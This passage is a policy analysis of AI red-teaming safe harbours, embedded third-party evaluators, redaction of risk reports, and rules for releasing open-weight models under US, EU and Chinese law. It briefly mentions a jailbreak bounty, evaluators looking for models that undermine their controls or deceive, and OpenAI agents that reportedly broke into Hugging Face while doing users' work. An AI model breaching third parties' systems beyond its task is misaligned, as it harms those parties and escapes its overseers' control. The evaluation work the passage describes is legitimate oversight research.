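Before anyone can decide whether to publish red-teaming results, testers must be free to look for problems. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass safeguards, which red-teamers have to attempt. Researchers who do so without permission may lose their accounts and could be sued.

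In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and not to close their accounts for that research (a technical safe harbour). They suggested that universities or other independent bodies vet the researchers, and that people who lose their accounts get a proper appeal. Independent vetting would also stop companies from giving access only to sympathetic researchers. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

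A year later, Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), on what should happen after someone finds a flaw. They proposed rules of conduct for testers and a standard report that describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and whom it affects. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, not only ordinary security bugs, and protect the people who send them. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose model might have the same flaw, which would have suited Zou and colleagues' case well.

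Companies have adopted some of this, and several now pay for reports of safety weaknesses. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous biology questions. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for many companies, has published standard safe-harbour terms for AI research that its customers can adopt. The law has changed less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt this kind of research from the ban on circumventing digital locks, partly because it thought the ban was not the main obstacle to the research.

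OpenAI's biology bounty required entrants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. There are good reasons to keep biology prompts secret, but the agreement lacked the deadline used in coordinated disclosure. If OpenAI had repaired a weakness badly or not at all, the person who found it could not have told anyone. A better agreement would keep the prompts secret and let the finder announce after 90 days whether the method still worked.

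### METR at Anthropic

Evaluators whom a developer invites in can see far more than other outsiders, and they negotiate the terms of publication with the developer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outsiders access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks.

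METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and EconoTimes notes that Anthropic itself decides what falls into them. Anthropic explains that some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as how much computing it uses, is commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators, including the consulting company Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

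Three weeks later, the arrangement produced its first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster improvement leaves a company less time to test each model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

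Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is better than a report with undisclosed cuts, but they still can't check the estimate. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it, which is a reason to want more experts to see it.

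The public version of a risk report can leave out details that the private version includes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though so far by a factor of less than two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97.

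The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and that difference can matter near a danger threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a judgement nobody outside could have reached from the public version alone.

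### Can METR act as a check?

Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the evaluator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

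METR's record answers part of this, since it is evidently willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) published a review which found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Its November review also disagreed with the company on an important point. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company that invites evaluators in can decline to invite them back, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

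Payment is a more serious problem with Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. It aims to publish a proposal on 15 December for how governments could support them.

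### OpenAI's four assessors

After Amodei's promise, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give evaluators the same kind of access. The programme that followed is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

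The projects are fairly short and specific. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

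That agreement has already been useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Without the right to discuss the project's limits, Apollo might later have had to publish an inconclusive result that readers could mistake for reassurance.

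Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes it as voluntary work with credible partners. Both points seem right. A limited scope also affects publication in a way that redaction rules don't, because assessors can't publish evidence they never saw, or even list it as missing.

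### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

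In a statement posted on 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). OpenAI also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

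The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and that, according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that their letter, addressed to the company's safety oversight bodies, said former colleagues had become "afraid to speak".

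Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. OpenAI could be telling the truth, since a company that lets evaluators in needs rules about what they may learn, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. Either way, the dismissals could discourage honest conversations with evaluators, because OpenAI employees know that contact with METR featured in a colleague's dismissal but don't know what he supposedly did wrong. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing the rule, with examples of what staff may tell an evaluator. These examples would fit in the section of its November protocols on discussions with employees.

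### Redactions under California law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

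The duty to describe redactions resembles what METR negotiated for itself, but it applies to the developer's own documents and does not depend on goodwill. The duty to keep the full version could matter more, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the state's attorney general suspected that a public summary was misleading, the full version would still exist for comparison.

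The weakness is that developers can make these cuts without a regulator's prior approval. "Trade secrets" is also a broad category that could cover much of what an expert would want to know, such as how much computing the testers used. The law's whistleblower protection wouldn't obviously help someone in Korbak's position. It covers certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but not those who report to an outside evaluator such as METR.

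### What secrecy costs

A developer that withholds its evidence asks the public to take its safety claims on trust. An independent evaluator helps only as much as readers can rely on it. Suppose readers think there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously dangerous, and an evaluator then rates the risk as low in a report with redacted evidence. If the evaluator would give that rating to about 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, the chance that this model is dangerous falls to about 1%. If friendship or fear of losing access raised the error rate for dangerous models to 50%, the chance would still be about 5.5%. Readers who could see the evidence would depend much less on guessing how reliable the evaluator is.

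Publishing weights avoids part of this problem. Outsiders could test GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's permission, but they need Anthropic's cooperation to check a claim about Mythos 5.2. Once outsiders have the weights, however, no finding can stop the release.

Withholding red-teaming results also has benefits. It keeps weapon-related procedures away from people who would use them. It may lead to more thorough testing, because some developers would look less hard or write less down if they had to publish every alarming result. Withholding research methods may also slow competitors, which is good for safety if a faster race leaves less time for testing. This last benefit is the most doubtful because it coincides with the developer's commercial interest, and outsiders who can't see the redacted material can't tell whether it was withheld for safety or for commercial advantage.

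Sharing results privately with more evaluators would allow some checking without publication, but it would also create more places from which secrets could leak. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and, in May, had tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Evaluators will be attractive targets as long as they hold several companies' secrets.

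A deadline for publishing redacted details would help here, as deadlines do with software flaws. Information about computing budgets or training methods loses much of its commercial value within a year or two, as competitors catch up. Developers could agree to publish such details after a fixed period, say 18 months, unless an outside body accepts a reason for extending it. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report on the first day, a short code that would change if anyone later altered the text. Developers would have more reason to describe the evidence accurately if they expected readers to see it eventually. Instructions that would help someone build a weapon stay dangerous for decades, so a second evaluator or a government institute would have to check those in private.

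## What each approach requires of law and release policy

Evaluators and developers can examine the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe to publish. A law on release has to specify whose judgement counts and what happens when neither side can prove its case. The four approaches have different rules for this, and when a model's safety is uncertain, the choice of rule usually determines whether it is published.

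### Four rules

| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | Who has to prove the case | What happens to a model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open by default | The developer, unless a government intervenes | Added harm that cheaper measures can't prevent | The government | The government restricts that model |
| Case-by-case review | The developer or a regulator | Added harm compared with existing tools, weighed against benefits | Whoever the law names | The developer delays the weights or only hosts the model |
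| Fixed threshold | Governments set the line and testers apply it | What the model can do without its safeguards | The developer, once tests put the model near the line | The weights stay closed, but vetted users can have hosted access |
| Testing, then staged access | The developer or an outside examiner, at each step | Tests, plus experience from the earlier steps | The developer | Access stops widening until the model passes |

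The open-by-default rule needs a notice period before the upload, because a government can't usefully restrict a model it learns of when everyone else does. Some supporters want to give open developers even more protection. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would normally shield a developer from liability as long as it meets stated conditions. Those conditions would then largely serve as a safety rule.

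Under case-by-case review, Kapoor and colleagues' six steps show how to compare a release with existing tools, but not which side loses if the comparison is inconclusive. A legislature could assign the burden of proof according to the possible damage. The regulator would have to prove its case when the risk is fraud, which banks can partly reverse, and the developer would have to prove its case when the risk is an epidemic.

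With a fixed threshold, most of the debate happens when governments set it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI like those the US Department of Energy uses for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for laboratories. Federal agencies would publish the levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would have its own required safeguards. Governments could add a ban on publishing weights at the upper levels.

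Staged access has the opposite weakness from open-by-default, because a developer that earns money from hosting a model has little reason to finish the tests that would let it release the weights. If a law is meant to lead to open release of models that prove safe, it should set a deadline for the examiner to pass the model or explain why not.

### One model under four rules

Suppose that in December 2026 an American company finishes a model that writes attack code nearly as well as the best closed models. Anyone with the weights could remove its refusals for a few hundred dollars. A closed model with the same skill has been on sale for five months, with filters and account bans, and no open model matches it yet.

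Under the open-by-default rule, the company would probably publish, because the government would have to prove added harm. The government's best evidence is the autumn's reports of AI-driven attacks, which don't separate the effect of open weights from that of stolen access to closed models. Test results could satisfy a sympathetic court, but the company would answer that criminals can already get this skill elsewhere.

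A case-by-case reviewer would check that answer. Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt one intrusion a year. With the best existing open model, 10% of attempts succeed, and with the new one 15% would. The closed model is as good as the new one, but only 200 of the criminals can get unrestricted access to it, through illegal resellers. Before the release, those 200 succeed 30 times and the other 800 succeed 80 times, for a total of 110 intrusions a year. Afterwards, all 1,000 have the new model and succeed 150 times, so the release adds 40 intrusions a year. It would have added 50 if the closed model had not existed, so the closed model reduces the harm added by the release by only a fifth.

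How soon another company publishes an equally good model matters more. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, and this closed model is already five months old. If an open equivalent appears in two months, withholding the weights prevents about seven intrusions in total. A reviewer might reasonably ask the company to wait those two months while defenders use a hosted version, and then let it publish. The forecast is the weak point, because a company that wants to publish has an incentive to predict that a competitor will soon do so.

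The fixed threshold gives a clearer answer. If governments had set it at the ability to write working exploits for current browsers, the weights would stay closed. The closed equivalent would make no difference, since its weights were not published either. But the rule would still bind American companies after a foreign developer had published the weights of an equally capable model. Governments would need a way to raise the threshold, and if they raised it automatically whenever a new open model crossed it, they would recreate the moving baseline that critics of marginal risk complain about.

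With staged access, the company would host the model first for vetted defenders and then for the public. The developer of the equivalent closed model has five months of records of blocked requests and banned accounts, which are useful here because they show what criminals try. Those records reveal little about a copy without refusals, so outside testers would also have to fine-tune the model. The model would probably stay hosted for now, mainly because nobody has set the standard it must meet before its weights are released.

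All four rules would let the company publish a model that can only summarise messages. Most versions would stop it from publishing a model if trials had shown that the model could guide a novice through making smallpox. The rules differ on models between these two, which now include the open models that are best at hacking.

### What American law requires now

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws let the developer decide whether to publish weights, so they are closest to the open-by-default rule, but they also require disclosure.

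California's SB 53 may not apply to the imagined model, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per active weight for each token of training text. If the model has 40 billion active weights and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of that threshold.

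Slater (2026) points out in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that safety bills often assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. An open-weight developer can't control distribution or what happens afterwards. Slater reports that open-source developers noticed such mismatches in recent California proposals and persuaded lawmakers to change the proposals without giving up the safety aims. That took legal and technical expertise, which volunteers often lack.

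Congress has not required federal approval for new models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported on 4 June that President Trump had signed an executive order on AI safety days earlier and that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements. The order only suggested that developers let the government review new models for 30 days.

The Commerce Department went much further with its export order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. The order worked like the fixed-threshold rule, except that instead of applying a threshold, an official decided on disputed evidence that a model had become too dangerous for foreigners. The developer then had to get permission to resume. The order worked only because Anthropic still held the weights.

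Since then the administration has relied on both agreement and pressure. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with Trump on 29 September. Earlier that month Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax". In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

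*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". In practice, the leading American companies apparently already need the administration's consent to release a model, although Congress has not written the standard or an appeals process into law. None of this obviously applies to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

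### The bills in Congress

Three bills would write into law a power to block models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a testing system for advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this last point a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

| Bill | Who tests | What the developer needs before release | Nearest rule |
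|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard, though the government can block a dangerous model | Case-by-case review |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence | Testing, then access |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with the government's safety standards | A fixed threshold, if regulators write the standards that way |

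The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the sponsors turned the draft's section on frontier models into a separate bill within seven weeks.

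That July version based developers' duties on their size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It aimed to replace a patchwork of state standards with uniform national ones. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

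Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is simpler to apply to open weights. It would require a developer to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, so the government would decide at the only time a refusal could be effective. Because revoking the licence later would achieve little, a sensible regulator would ask for more evidence before licensing the weights than before licensing the same model as a service.

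Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government staff would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, a power Hashim thinks would let them ban fully automated research. These controls on internal use and development matter for publication too, because a dangerous model can leak or escape before anyone has decided to release it.

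The bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Open models have recently taken about a third of that time to catch up with a closed one.

Government testing would also require a large, expert staff. Commenting on an earlier framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a testing requirement is binding only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can keep pace with releases. But it adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. This supports the SAFE AI Act's choice of government testing, at least while the number of developers stays small.

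Anthropic refused to sign the July letter, yet its draft bill, which Politico published in October, resembles the open-by-default rule more than that refusal would suggest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a risk, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

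The imagined model would probably pass. If each intrusion cost $1 million, the release would add $40 million of damage a year, and even the total of $150 million would be far below the limit. A single disastrous attack could exceed it, but the government would have to show that one was imminent. That is especially hard with open weights, because the harm may come months later from a version that someone else has modified.

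*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft bill arguably makes a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. That seems right if one counts the informal power the administration used in June. Anthropic can reply that companies need protection from arbitrary orders, since it has just received one. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to rewrite part of the draft after the criticism.

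*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a further proposal, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. None of these proposals is likely to become law this year. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

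### Whether the SAFE AI Act would end open weights

Opponents of strict testing rules often say that the rules would end open-weight AI even though they don't mention it. Techdirt's Mike Masnick said in July that Anthropic opposed a ban on open models but wanted "to ban everything that makes them good". Critics could easily make the same charge against the SAFE AI Act because it is the strictest of the bills.

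Hashim and colleagues describe no provision that prohibits publishing weights. The sponsors' announcement of the outline, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not mention open models either. It describes planned requirements for frontier AI, civil penalties for breaking them, and targeted authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. None of this should apply to a small or outdated open model, but three of the bill's powers could make it very hard to publish the weights of a frontier model.

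The safety standards matter most. Their effect, like that of the tests Amodei proposed, depends on what regulators measure. A duty to monitor users, for example, would rule out every open model.

The emergency power raises a similar difficulty because it works only on hosted models. Regulators who want to keep it effective will be tempted to refuse open release for all frontier models, even those that pass the tests.

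The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company that can monitor and correct its model can manage this risk. But if 100,000 people run copies of a published model, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing $100 million of damage, the expected cost is $10 million a year for as long as people use those copies. The developer would bear this cost for a product it gives away, and insurers might refuse to cover it.

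How far that liability reaches depends on the word "unintended". If a criminal tells a model to break into a hospital, he intended the harm, so the developer might owe nothing. The case for liability is clearer when an agent breaks into another company while doing its user's ordinary work, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. Congress would also have to decide who counts as the developer of a copy that someone else has fine-tuned.

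The claim is wrong to describe a ban, but it could prove a fairly accurate forecast for the most capable models. The sponsors, who are still asking for comments, could remove much of the doubt by saying that testers should judge open models by their capabilities without safeguards, and that liability passes to whoever substantially modifies a model.

### The European exemption and its limit

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, EU lawmakers scrambled to change the AI Act when generative models appeared. The Act gives open models a partial exemption. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. It then doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies that build on their models. It must still have a copyright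 policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The licence condition excludes some well-known models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it makes large users obtain separate commercial permission, so Kimi K3 would probably fail the condition because of its $20 million revenue clause.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold because of their abilities. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial methods, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The security duty makes little sense once anyone can download the model's files.

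At 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the imagined model is just over this threshold. Its developer could argue to the Commission that the model isn't capable enough to pose a systemic risk, but the argument would probably fail because the model's hacking skill is near the frontier. The developer could still publish the weights after doing the required work, because the Act doesn't forbid open release at any level of capability.

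European law therefore comes closest to case-by-case review, and uses compute to determine which models need it. The developer makes the first judgement, and the Commission can overrule it later. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are strong over a hosted service, but a recall of published weights would mainly stop European companies from offering the model openly, so the threat of a fine before release is likely to matter more.

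### China's encouragement and control

The Chinese government promotes open models more actively than the American government. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for support for open-source communities and encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' records. Publishing good models wins users abroad for Chinese companies and makes other countries less dependent on American suppliers.

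The same government tightly controls the output of AI services at home. Rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to prevent forbidden content, and many must file their algorithms and pass a security assessment. The rules do not apply to organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. A company could therefore release weights worldwide with less formal review than it would need to offer a chatbot in China, although most large developers do both.

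This combination is less contradictory than it sounds, because Beijing's controls were mainly about information, and a programmer in Brazil who fine-tunes Qwen doesn't threaten them. Hacking and biological weapons are different because a foreign criminal can use a Chinese model for either purpose against Chinese targets.

Chinese developers now seem to be becoming somewhat less open. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on weights.

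The companies' decisions may have had different causes. A company that has already attracted users with free models has a commercial reason to charge for the best one, whatever its government thinks. Moonshot's and Z.ai's precautions look more like safety measures, and both companies published in the end.

Beijing could legally restrict model weights by adding them to its list of controlled technology exports. It added certain recommendation algorithms to that list in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Restricting weights would be a large change for American policy, because the argument that users will simply turn to Chinese models depends on Chinese developers being free to publish their best ones.

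### Licences and free speech

A rule that requires permission to publish is a prior restraint, and American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints on speech. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, and the closest precedents concern software.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The ruling covered only source code, not the compiled version that a machine runs. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

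Model weights resemble compiled code in that nobody writes them line by line and people can't understand an idea by reading them. Researchers do learn from studying them, so developers can argue that publishing weights is protected speech, but their argument is weaker than Bernstein's was for source code.

Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order that forbade a magazine to post it or link to it. The court applied a less demanding test because the order targeted the program's function. A government that wanted to license weights could argue that it was trying to prevent computer break-ins, not suppress opinions, and this is probably its best argument.

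The Constitution could also shift the burden of proof from developers to the government. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 decision about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court itself, and carry the burden of proof there. If judges applied those safeguards to model weights, a statute that made developers prove their models safe would be hard to defend. The fixed threshold and staged access both put that burden on developers, so they face the greatest legal risk, while the open-by-default rule faces almost none.

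Courts don't require all these safeguards when a licensing rule applies regardless of what people say, but they still expect clear standards. A published pass mark, a deadline for the regulator's decision and a prompt appeal would make a licensing law easier to defend, and would have prevented much of the confusion in June.

### After the files are out

A licensing law is much easier to enforce before a model is uploaded than after. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up about 753 gigabytes, which someone with a one-gigabit connection can download in under two hours. Hugging Face showed 410,000 downloads a month. At that rate, an order to remove the files three days after the upload would have come after about 41,000 downloads, and a single user could put the model on another site.

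Governments have tried to withdraw other kinds of files after publication. In 2013 the American company Defense Distributed posted plans for a plastic pistol that people could print at home. Within days, the State Department demanded their removal. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times and copied them to file-sharing networks.

Finding illegal copies of a model is harder than finding illegal copies of a film. A regulator can identify an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but a little fine-tuning changes the fingerprint completely. Investigators could still compare the weights with the original statistically if they had the file, but they usually won't have it because a criminal can run the model privately.

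A law could still apply to the websites that distribute models, the cloud companies that run them for customers, and the businesses that build products on them. Rules for websites and businesses would be fairly easy to enforce, but they would do little to stop a determined attacker.

Cloud companies are a better target for regulation, because few criminals own the hardware for the largest models. Governments could require companies that run these models for customers to filter requests and close abusive accounts. Companies that only rent out processors are harder to regulate, because they can't easily tell what a customer is running without inspecting private work, and a customer who dislikes the rules can rent from another country.

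Penalties for the original developer can deter the next release if the developer has staff, money or customers within the law's reach. A foreign company with none of these can ignore a fine. An employee who leaks the weights anonymously might also escape punishment, which is a reason for a release law to require developers to secure models that fail the test.

Legislators could also require notice before any frontier model's weights go online, even under the open-by-default rule. For 30 days before release, say, the developer would share its test results privately with government testers and let the maintainers of widely used software use the model to look for flaws in their own programs. This would burden speech less than requiring a licence. An American law couldn't compel Z.ai to give such notice, though Z.ai did something similar voluntarily in August.
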